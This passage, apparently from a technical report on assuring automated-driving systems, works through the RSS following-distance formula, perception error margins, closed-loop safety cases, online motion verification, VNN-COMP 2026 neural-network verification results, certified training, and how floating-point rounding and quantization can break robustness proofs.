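If the result is negative, d is zero. The car's own speed is v, and the car ahead drives at u. The response time is ρ, and a is the strongest acceleration the car may apply before it responds. After that it brakes with at least b, while B is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s²:

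| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance covered at the current speed during the response time | 15.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if the car accelerates during that time | 0.4 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Braking distance from the resulting 31.5 m/s | 124.0 m |
| −u²/(2B) | Braking distance of the car ahead, which adds to the available room | −56.3 m |
| d | Minimum gap | about 83 m |

In this worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as expected while the car behind first speeds up and then brakes gently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing the two stopping distances is enough. An induction extends the result to a whole drive. Whenever the gap falls below d, the car behind must start braking at b or harder within ρ, and continue until it stops or the gap is safe again. Each dangerous episode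 therefore ends without a collision, and the next one begins from a safe gap.

The result depends heavily on the parameters. d falls to 42 m if the car can commit to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, and rises to about 125 m if a wet road allows only 3 m/s². B is a guess at how hard the car ahead could brake, and the proof fails if that car brakes harder. An infinite B would avoid that risk, but the car would then treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 139 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values.

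Their proof is an argument in prose. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the RSS rules are not formalized in logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) closes part of this gap for driving along a lane, with a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The paper also translates its model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and derives monitors that measure how well a simulated car agrees with the model.

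### Five metres of error

The formula uses the true gap, but a checker only has perception's estimate of it. If perception overestimates the gap by 5 m, the checker intervenes at an estimated 83 m when the true gap is 78 m. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment, the car behind is 5 m short of the distance it needs to stop. It hits the stationary car at √(2 × 4 × 5) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h, even though the checker followed its rule exactly.

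The remedy is to add the largest possible error to the threshold, so that the checker intervenes at a measured gap of 88 m. Errors in measured speed need a margin too. If the car ahead drives at 29 m/s and the perception system measures 30 m/s, the formula gives a gap that is 3.7 m too short.

A margin only works if someone can defend the bound behind it, for example with the statistical methods that Geng and colleagues applied to the racing car. A margin does not help if the network fails to detect the car ahead, because the checker then has no gap to compare with d.

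### From a pedestrian goal to component requirements

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) turns assumptions like these into requirements. It divides an automated driving system into components for sensing, planning and acting, which form a feedback loop with the surroundings. A safety requirement on the vehicle concerns the whole loop, while component requirements concern what passes between the parts. Engineers therefore have to show that if the components meet their requirements, the vehicle will meet its own. Reviews and tests can easily miss a gap between the two sets of requirements. For instance, a car may drive too fast past a roadside pedestrian, and the mistake only becomes apparent if the pedestrian steps out seconds later.

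Their example starts from the goal of pedestrian safety, which they define by the average time between collisions. Impacts below 10 km/h may occur at most once in 100,000 hours, and the limit becomes ten times stricter with each higher band of impact speed, reaching once in a billion hours above 40 km/h. They assume that on urban roads at 50 km/h, a pedestrian appears in the car's way once in 1,000 hours, so at most 1% of these encounters (1,000/100,000) may end in an impact below 10 km/h.

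Krook and colleagues deal with the percentage separately. For the proof, they replace the 1% goal with an absolute guarantee that there are no impacts with pedestrians, and they model each part of the loop:

| Part | Model used in the proof | Role in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | If the situation is not safe, request the hardest braking | Requirement on the planner |
| Sensing | Within sensor range, the estimated position is at most ε beyond the true one, and a pedestrian ahead of the car is also estimated to be ahead | Requirement on perception |
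| Acting | The real acceleration exceeds the requested one by at most δ | Requirement on brakes and drive |
| ODD | The car does not reverse, and the pedestrian's speed is between 0 and 10 | Assumption without evidence |

The proof has to show that the four models together imply the guarantee. In the safety case, it supports a single goal, that the formal model is correct with respect to the guarantee, and is the only evidence for that goal. The models of the three components become their specifications, and separate goals limit how often each component may violate its specification. The limits could be 0.6% of encounters for sensing and 0.2% each for planning and acting. Together they allow violations in at most 1% of encounters, even if the failures are related.

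In this structure, a proof replaces much of the reviewing and testing otherwise needed to show that the breakdown is correct. Like a perception contract, it also yields a derived requirement on perception, with the tolerance ε corresponding to the 5 m in the RSS example. Engineers can largely check this requirement on recorded data before the planner exists, and the data stay relevant when the planner changes. But a new planner may take the car to places from which the sensors see pedestrians differently, so the recordings have to cover those views too.

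Krook and colleagues illustrate the method with abstract models and assume that a proof exists, so they provide a template rather than a finished safety case. The ODD model needs particular care because it limits the pedestrian's speed to 10 without giving a unit. If the unit is metres per second, the limit is a sprinting speed, but if it is kilometres per hour, the limit is a jogging speed that a running child would exceed.

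If a component violates its model, the proof no longer limits the impact speed, so a car whose detector misses a pedestrian entirely may hit the person at 50 km/h. The parallel branch of the safety case for impacts above 40 km/h allows these in only one in a million encounters. The 0.6% can therefore cover errors that lead to slight impacts, but complete misses need a far stricter limit. To support 0.6% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 500 independent encounters without a violation, compared with about three million for one in a million.

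### Checking every planned motion on the road

RSS fixes its rules in advance. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2020) presents a method that instead verifies each planned motion while the car is driving. The motion can come from any planner, including a neural network.

The checker first predicts everywhere other road users could be at each moment if they moved legally. It then finds the last point on the planned path from which the car can still reach a safe state. From there, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may follow the planned path only if the checker has attached such a trajectory to it.

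The safety proof again uses induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each planning cycle, the car follows a new motion if the checker verifies it, and otherwise continues with the previous one, whose fail-safe ending is still valid. If the calculation fails or takes too long, the car may brake unnecessarily, but the proof still holds.

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW 7 Series. In one experiment, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. When the planner accelerated towards a foam car, the checker stopped the BMW directly in front of it. In another experiment, a vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The car remained safe in every drive, and each verification took less than 40 milliseconds.

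These drives are good evidence for the planning and control of emergency manoeuvres, but weaker evidence for perception. The vehicle that cut in existed only in the BMW's internal model of its surroundings, so no sensor had to detect it. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.

They then examined how often the checker would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and the researchers ran the checker on the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 attempts, or 98.4%. The percentages they report for the other 101 correspond to these counts:

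| Reason for intervening | Attempts | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Failure of the optimization program | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff consider this barely noticeable to passengers, but it might be more noticeable to the driver behind. Needless braking is itself a hazard, and the collision proof does not limit how often it occurs.

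Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee also depends on assumptions about other people. It covers legal behaviour, although the prediction can adjust when an individual road user breaks the rules. The settings for the test drives also cap the predicted speed of pedestrians at 2 m/s, which is slower than a person running.

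More cautious settings and longer fail-safe manoeuvres both make the predicted sets larger. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 3.5 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s can move 7 m in any direction. Braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² would double both the stopping time and the distance the pedestrian can cover, and the checker would reject many more plans.

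Because the method accepts any planner, researchers can also use it with systems that are infeasible to verify directly. For example, *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets and fail-safe plans to driving decisions made by a large language model.

### A neural network inside the checker

Reachable sets can take a long time to compute. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, train a neural network to predict them. It takes ranges for six quantities that describe the car's motion, such as position and speed, and for the acceleration and steering commands, and outputs the ranges one step later. The training data came from the verifier NNV, which took about ten seconds per step in their tests, compared with a tenth of a second for the network.

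The network's sets are not sound. Fan and colleagues measure recall, the share of NNV's set of positions that the predicted set covers. A sound replacement for NNV's set would need a recall of 1 every time. In tests with a single car, average recall was 0.986 after one step and 0.951 after five. If NNV's set is 4 m long and 2 m wide, a recall of 0.95 means the predicted set misses 0.4 m². If the missing area is a strip across the front, the car could be 20 cm beyond the front of the set the checker uses.

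The network's safety verdicts matched NNV's in all 200 random experiments, half with one car and half with two. That is encouraging, but if the true disagreement rate were 1.5%, all 200 verdicts would still match about one time in twenty. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of inaccurate verdicts.

A developer could restore soundness by proving a bound on the network's error and enlarging every predicted set by that amount. The network has only a few inputs, all with physical meanings, so proving a global property in the sense of ISO/IEC 24029-2 is conceivable. But the network is built from self-attention layers, which are especially hard to verify. Without such a bound, the checker itself contains an unproved component of the kind it was meant to guard against.

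Fan and colleagues' fallback is also weaker, because when their checker rejects a command, the car brakes at 3 m/s² with no fail-safe plan verified beforehand. The checker is faster than NNV, but it takes about half a second to compute five steps, which look one second ahead. Pek and Althoff plan five seconds ahead in under 40 milliseconds, though with a simpler vehicle model and on different hardware.

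### What Part 6 covers

Most of Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies to an RSS checker in the ordinary way, as it does to the runtime monitor for Audi's lane network. Engineers can write the requirement as a contract, much like the brake contract in SPARK:

measured gap − 5 < d ⇒ requested braking ≥ 4

They can prove that the code satisfies it, trace it to the goal of avoiding rear-end collisions, inspect the code line by line and measure test coverage. The proof has to account for rounding, since a value of d that is slightly too small would let the car follow too closely.

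Online verification is harder to bring up to this standard. Pek and Althoff's implementation uses Python, C++ and an optimizer that sometimes fails. A production version might not need a proof that the optimizer is correct, because a much smaller program could check that each fail-safe trajectory avoids the predicted sets and ends in a safe state, and discard any that does not. The prediction would still need full verification. Pek's (2020) thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, lists an "ASIL-D compliant safety layer" among the perspectives for future work.

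The proof that Krook and colleagues call for falls outside the tables in Part 6 of ISO 26262. They point out that these tables generally treat software as turning inputs into outputs, and that the standard makes no recommendation about formal methods for feedback systems. A company can still use a closed-loop proof to justify its requirements, but it has to make its own case for the proof's value.

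### Why the burden moves to perception

A checker can catch planning errors by comparing the plan with a description of the surroundings, but it has nothing to compare that description with. If the planner and checker rely on the same pedestrian detector and it misses someone, the plan can endanger that person without the checker detecting it. The planner and checker are then not independent enough to justify a high ASIL for the checker and a low one for everything else.

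Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond with redundancy, so that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. These figures are plausible if the subsystems fail independently. Each can then fail once in about 32,000 hours, because the chance that both fail in the same hour is the square of that rate, or one in a billion. About 95,000 hours without a failure would support the one-in-32,000 rate for each subsystem with 95% confidence.

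But heavy fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. If shared causes like this make just 1% of one subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the two fail together about 300 times as often as the target allows. Data from each subsystem alone would not reveal how often they fail together.

The envelope makes perception's task smaller. To keep a following distance, the checker needs the position and speed of whatever is ahead, but not its type. Radar with conventional signal processing can supply much of that, as Salay and Czarnecki suggested for their obstacle requirement. Pek and Althoff's predictions also need the object's type, because a pedestrian and a van can move in different ways. Radar may detect a person in dark clothes at the kerb poorly, so the safety case still depends on a learned detector to report that someone is there.

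## Robustness proofs for traffic sign classifiers and object detectors

Verifying the network that reads the camera image is the direct way to support the detector behind a safety envelope with a proof. VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, is the best public record of how far this works, because its organizers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part in the July 2026 edition. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a newcomer built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

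### Forty-five traffic sign problems without a proof

One of the competition's benchmarks comes from Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timişoara. They trained three networks to sort photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and take images 30, 48 or 64 pixels square. For each network, the researchers picked three test images at random and asked whether the class stays the same when every input value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably brightness levels out of 255. This makes 45 problems, and a tool has eight minutes for each.

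No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one, while the other ten tools solved none. Most of the proofs are therefore missing because the networks are not robust. Each image appears in five problems, and a counterexample at a small radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius. The 36 counterexamples therefore show that at least eight of the nine images have one at radius 15, which is about 6% of the brightness range.

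The remaining nine problems are hard because these networks are binarized. Most of their weights and activations take only the values −1 and 1, which suits a car with little computing power but makes verification harder for tools that rely on bounds. If the input to a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01, so a small input range gives a small output range. A binarized neuron with the same input range may output either −1 or 1. Shrinking ε narrows the output range only once the neuron's input can no longer change sign.

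The traffic sign problems date from 2023, so developers have had three years to adapt their tools. In the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the problems were still in the extended track, which is for benchmarks on which fewer than half of the teams voted to be scored. The problems moved to the regular track in 2026.

The benchmark's network for 64-pixel images classifies 96% of the German test images correctly, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs from the classes that the countries share. A certificate for a German photograph covers only images within a given pixel radius of it, so it does not measure this loss of accuracy.

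### Why size is a poor guide

The winning tool's results on other image benchmarks show how unevenly verification scales:

| Benchmark | Input values | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG16 (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
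| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | 8,112 | – | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The largest network, VGG16, has the best record. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this 138-million-parameter image classifier within time limits that average 20 minutes. But some of those properties let only a single pixel change. When only a few inputs can vary, the values of most neurons hardly change, so for verification the network behaves almost like a much smaller one. Other VGG16 properties let all 150,528 input values change, but Ladner and colleagues do not state by how much, so the 18 proofs do not establish robustness to any particular disturbance.

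The CIFAR-100 networks, one of which is nearly identical to the standard ResNet-18, are a better guide to ordinary classifiers. Both are larger than the traffic sign networks, yet α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties about them. They use ReLUs, and their developers trained them with a verifier's bounds. The benchmark leaves out images for which quick bounds already give a proof, so the proved share of all test images would be higher.

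### From one label to 845 boxes

A proof about a 43-class sign classifier has to establish 42 inequalities, one for each wrong class. A detector's output is far more complicated. The competition's YOLO network divides the image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each, for a total of 845 boxes described by 21,125 numbers. A proof about the detector also requires a decision about which of these boxes count as detecting the pedestrian.

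Most of the boxes a detector proposes are empty or duplicates, so it usually finishes with a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. The program keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the rest. A tiny change in the image can alter the result abruptly. If two people stand close together and their boxes overlap slightly less than the limit, one box growing by a pixel may push the overlap past the limit, and the program then deletes the box with lower confidence. To cover this step, a verifier would have to account for every order in which the boxes might rank by confidence.

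The property also needs a measure of whether a box is in the right place, and developers commonly use intersection over union (IoU). IoU divides one area by another, so it is not linear in the box's edges. Interval bounds can still handle it, and a method called IBP IoU (for interval bound propagation) uses them to do so.

Suppose the label is a square with edges at 10 and 30 pixels in both directions, and a verifier has proved that each edge of the predicted box stays within one pixel of the label's edge. The two boxes then share between 18 × 18 = 324 and 20 × 20 = 400 square pixels. The predicted box covers between 324 and 22 × 22 = 484. The union is the sum of the two areas minus the shared part, so interval arithmetic puts it between

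324 + 400 − 400 = 324 and 484 + 400 − 324 = 560

Dividing gives an IoU between 324/560 ≈ 0.58 and 400/324 ≈ 1.23. The upper bound is impossible because no IoU exceeds 1. The lower bound is too pessimistic because it combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest.

A tighter calculation checks the 16 combinations of extreme edge positions. One of these must be the worst case, because moving an edge away from the label's edge, inwards or outwards, can only lower the IoU. Here the worst case is the smallest box, with an IoU of 324/400 = 0.81. If the property requires an IoU of at least 0.7, the tighter bounds prove the property, but the crude ones do not.

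Even the proved 0.81 would not show that Hawkins's SR3 is met, because a box with a good IoU can still put a stop sign several metres from its true position.

Interval bounds can also pass through program logic applied to a network's output. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe a framework that turns symbolic rules into arithmetic and propagates intervals through the network and the rules together to check whether a small change in the input can affect the conclusion. They note that the framework gives up completeness to scale better.

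### What the YOLO benchmark proves

The α,β-CROWN developers proposed the YOLO benchmark, which avoids both the clean-up step and the overlap score by defining its property on the network's raw output. For every permitted change to the image, at least one box must still predict the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. This makes verification easier, because one box that meets the condition for every input in the set is enough for a proof.

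α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, with an average limit of five minutes each, and no tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that optimizes its bounds but never branches, proved only eight. Almost all the proofs therefore depend on dividing the problem into pieces.

These proofs apply to a much reduced detector. To make verification easier, the developers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels as input. At that size, a pedestrian who fills a tenth of the image's height is about five pixels tall. The developers also trained the network on deliberately disturbed images.

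The property is also narrow. Its published description sets no limit on how far a box may move and does not rule out false detections, so a network that reported a pedestrian in every cell would satisfy the property on every image of a pedestrian. For the stop sign detector, such a proof would be relevant to SR1 for the frames it covers, but not to SR2 or SR3.

Another detector benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, has networks with about 100,000 parameters but only two effective inputs. Four tools settled all 39 problems, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the input set into small pieces until it has an answer for each.

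### Segmentation, video and point clouds

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, kerb or person, to every pixel. For a 64 × 64 pixel image and ten classes, a robustness property consists of 4,096 × 9 = 36,864 inequalities. A verifier will seldom prove them all, so the natural result to report is the share of pixels whose class provably stays the same. That share can mislead because a distant person may fill only 50 of the 4,096 pixels, and a verifier could then prove 98.8% of the image stable without covering any part of the person.

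NNV computes reachable sets for segmentation networks with relaxed reachability, a method that Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues published in 2021. The method computes looser sets to save time, and NNV now uses it more widely. In the competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, the tool tries relaxed sets first, then tighter ones if the proof fails, and finally exact ones where possible. NNV's statistical option, which gives no proof, also draws on segmentation research. This suggests that sound methods become too slow as images grow.

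*NNV3* (2026) presents a new version of the tool that adds support for video classifiers and for graph neural networks, which work on items and the connections between them. It offers sound and probabilistic modes. Video matters for cars because missing an object in several consecutive frames is more dangerous than missing it in one. But a video classifier gives one label to a whole clip and does not locate people in it. A ten-frame clip also has ten times as many inputs as a single image.

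A robustness property for LiDAR can let each point move by a few centimetres, which is a reasonable model of measurement noise. But Ivanov and colleagues' racing car crashed because shiny surfaces made points disappear from its scans. A scan with a missing point is not in any small neighbourhood of the complete scan, so a developer would have to specify missing points separately. Even if only five of 1,000 points are missing, there are about eight trillion possible combinations.

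Some detectors also sort the points into a grid of cells before passing them to the network. If a cell ends at 10 m, a point that moves 2 cm, from 9.99 m to 10.01 m, changes cells, and the network's input changes abruptly. As with the binarized neurons, bounds cannot narrow this large change from a small movement.

### Vision transformers

In a transformer, self-attention layers relate every part of an image to every other part. These layers multiply uncertain values by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. If two values each lie between 1 and 3, their product can lie anywhere between 1 and 9, and no linear function describes it exactly. Branching on whether a ReLU is on or off does not remove the error from approximating the product linearly.

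The two networks in the competition's vision transformer benchmark are tiny for that reason, with two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters and input images of 32 × 32 pixels. Their developers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of the test images correctly, even with just ten classes. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each for changes of one brightness level out of 255.

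One tool, ACT, reported all 200 cases in the transformer benchmark as proved. That result deserves caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's developers had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that reported every case as robust would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Brightness, blur and a moving camera

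Changes with a physical meaning can be easier to verify than independent changes to each pixel because they involve fewer unknowns. Uniform darkening has only one, a factor s that multiplies every pixel value. Team B from the section on ISO/IEC 24029-2 let s range from 0.6 to 1. Suppose an early neuron detects edges by subtracting one pixel's value, 150, from its neighbour's, 200. Under darkening, the difference is 50s, which stays between 30 and 50, so the edge remains visible. If a verifier doesn't track that both pixels share the same s, it treats their values as varying independently over 90 to 150 and 120 to 200. The computed difference then ranges from −30 to 110, so the edge may seem to vanish or reverse.

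A developer can keep the connection by placing a layer in front of the network. This layer takes s as its only input and outputs the darkened image. Blur can be handled similarly if the developer models it as a blend of the sharp image and a fixed blurred copy, because the share of the copy is again a single number. Rotation is harder because the image software interpolates between neighbouring pixels, so each pixel's new value follows a curve as the angle changes. The verifier then has to divide the range of angles into slices and enclose the curve in each.

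MetaRoom, a benchmark from robotics, deals with camera movement. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see from slightly different positions. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties for images of 32 × 56 pixels and refuted six. The permitted movements are tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a forward movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

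The way these problems define the set of input images is probably part of the reason. The developers recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, then let the pixels vary independently within those limits. The resulting set contains every real view, so the method is sound. But the set also contains many images that no camera movement could produce, and larger movements would add far more of them.

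The cGAN benchmark uses a learned generator instead of a formula to draw a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The combined network has only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This property is much closer to a safety requirement than a correct class label is, because a following-distance checker needs that estimate. Of 21 properties, α,β-CROWN proved eight and refuted 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can draw, which are at most 64 pixels square.

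### How far away a car's network is

A colour camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels delivers 6.2 million values per image, 767 times as many as the competition's YOLO network takes as input. Only the Collins Aerospace benchmark comes close, with 1.2 million inputs. All six of its properties were false, so each could be settled with a single counterexample image rather than a proof covering every image in the set.

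The gap in parameters depends on the architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that autonomous vehicles increasingly use foundation models, large general-purpose networks that can combine images with language and actions. They think verifying such models directly poses severe problems of scale and specification. A car's model with one billion parameters, a modest size for a foundation model, would be about seven times as large as VGG16 but 13,000 times as large as the larger network in the vision transformer benchmark. The second comparison is fairer, because foundation models are usually transformers and that benchmark lets every pixel vary.

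Memory is one obstacle, because a verifier that keeps linear bounds in terms of the inputs needs one coefficient for every pair of an input and a bounded value. For all 21,125 outputs of the YOLO network and its 8,112 inputs, that is 171 million coefficients, or about 0.7 gigabytes at four bytes each. The full camera image with the same number of outputs would require over 500 gigabytes, while the graphics processor that most teams chose has 24. Tools can reduce memory use by working on a few outputs at a time, but this takes longer.

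Branching is another obstacle. The verifier has to approximate or branch only at unstable ReLUs, whose input can be either positive or negative within the input set. A wider input set makes more ReLUs unstable. Bounds can also loosen from layer to layer. If each layer doubled their excess width, 20 layers would multiply it by about a million. Looser bounds make more ReLUs appear unstable, so the verifier has to branch more often to recover the lost precision.

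The ReluSplitter benchmark demonstrates this effect. Its developers, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrite a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. In their benchmark, which includes both original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN proved 96 properties, PyRAT proved 70 and SuperSimple proved 28. Whether a proof succeeds depends on how a network computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves. A car maker could retrain a detector, see the same behaviour in every test and find that the verifier can no longer prove the detector's robustness.

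Even when a tool succeeds, the time each proof takes limits how many images it can cover. At ten images per second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 images. If each proof took 100 seconds, one machine would need almost 42 days for that hour. Developers can run many machines in parallel before release, but they must still choose a small sample of images.

### Training a network to be verified

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the output over a neighbourhood of each image and penalizes the network if the worst case within those bounds is wrong, so the network learns weights for which even crude bounds are tight.

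The small braking network from the first section illustrates the aim. Around the readings (1.0, 0.5), it computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.2), and interval bounds put the score between 0.5 and 1.1. A network that computes only ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) gives the same scores in this neighbourhood, and interval bounds give its exact range, 0.7 to 0.9. The simpler network is easy to verify, but it can no longer respond to the second reading outside this neighbourhood. Certified training lowers accuracy in much the same way, by discouraging complicated calculations that might have helped with difficult images.

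Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks in this way for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
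|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certified training makes proofs possible for thousands of images, but accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows. Training for changes of eight levels instead of two lowers the standard network's accuracy on undisturbed CIFAR-10 images from 84% to 57%. An emergency braking system could hardly use a detector that lost this much accuracy in clear daylight in exchange for proofs about small changes. Eight levels is also only a tenth of the change that Team B's darkening makes to a bright pixel.

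Verifying even these networks takes a lot of computing time. The tool reached its time limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and those timeouts alone took about five weeks of computing.

The undecided images also make the networks hard to compare. At radius 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, against 60.3% for the wide network. If every undecided image were robust, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. The wide network is more accurate and may also be more robust, but a developer who selects by certified accuracy would reject it because the verifier ran out of time.

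## Proofs for quantized and compiled networks

The competition's verifiers mostly treat a trained network as a formula over real numbers, but a car runs a program derived from that network. After training, developers typically export the network to a file, convert its numbers to a format with fewer bits and compile it into instructions for a particular chip. These steps may hardly change accuracy on a test set, but even a slight change in the output can make a certificate false for some of the inputs it covers.

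### What changes on the way to the chip

Most networks are trained with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but not 16,777,217. A program that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 0, because the addition rounds back to 16,777,216. A program that subtracts first gets 1. With real numbers, both orders give 1, so a proof over real numbers can't distinguish the two programs.

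A neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of these additions depends on the chip, the software library and how many images the program processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run.

Compilers also merge operations to save time, which can change a network's output even though the formula is the same. Suppose a network multiplies a value by 0.35 twice, on a chip that keeps two decimal places. For an input of 9, the chip computes 3.15 and then 1.1025, which it stores as 1.10. If the compiler merges the two multiplications in advance, it stores their product, 0.1225, as 0.12, and the chip computes 1.08.

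The chip maker's library may offer several kernels (routines tuned for particular hardware) for one operation, and some use a different algorithm. Winograd convolution, for example, is faster than the usual methods but has larger rounding errors.

Quantization usually changes the numbers far more, because it replaces each one with a small integer times a fixed step. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives the example of Tesla's self-driving chip, which stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers. An 8-bit format with four digits after the binary point has steps of 1/16, about half a million times the spacing of 32-bit floats just above 1.

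A proof still holds after rounding if the rounding changes the network's output by less than the proof's margin. In the small braking network from the first section, the score is at least 0.7 for all permitted readings and the car brakes when the score reaches 0.6, so the margin is 0.1. If the chip rounds each of the two hidden values to the nearest multiple of 0.05, each value is off by at most 0.025 and the score by at most 0.05, so the car still brakes.

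With steps of 0.16, the error can reach 0.16, which exceeds the margin, and the outcome depends on how the chip rounds. At the readings (0.90, 0.43), the hidden values are 0.47 and 0.23. Rounding to the nearest multiple gives 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64, and the car brakes. A chip that always rounds down gets 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.48, and the car does not brake. (Rounding to the nearest multiple happens to be safe for all permitted readings, because the score is then a multiple of 0.16 and never falls below 0.64.)

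### Verified images that fail in floating point

Even without quantization, rounding can invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained one small network on MNIST handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs. They proved robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and ran the networks with five convolution kernels available in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for NVIDIA GPUs.

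The experiment used 32 images from each dataset, adjusted so that the proof only just succeeded. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and kernel, it found a misclassified image inside the neighbourhood that MIPVerify had certified. Every kernel failed for at least eight of its 64 images, and the Winograd kernel failed for 32.

The rate of 82 in 320 comes from images with almost no margin, so it does not apply to ordinary certificates. In the hardest case that the search solved, the correct class initially led by only 0.00032 in the network's score. A proof with a much larger margin is therefore probably safe from this kind of error in an ordinary network. But Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed gap, such as proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it for 0.09999. Nobody has proved that such a gap is large enough, and the error can be much larger in a network with unusual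 weights.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier and an earlier relative of the competition winner, did better on the same digits. It proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the adjusted ones, because its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. However, Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof with all five kernels.

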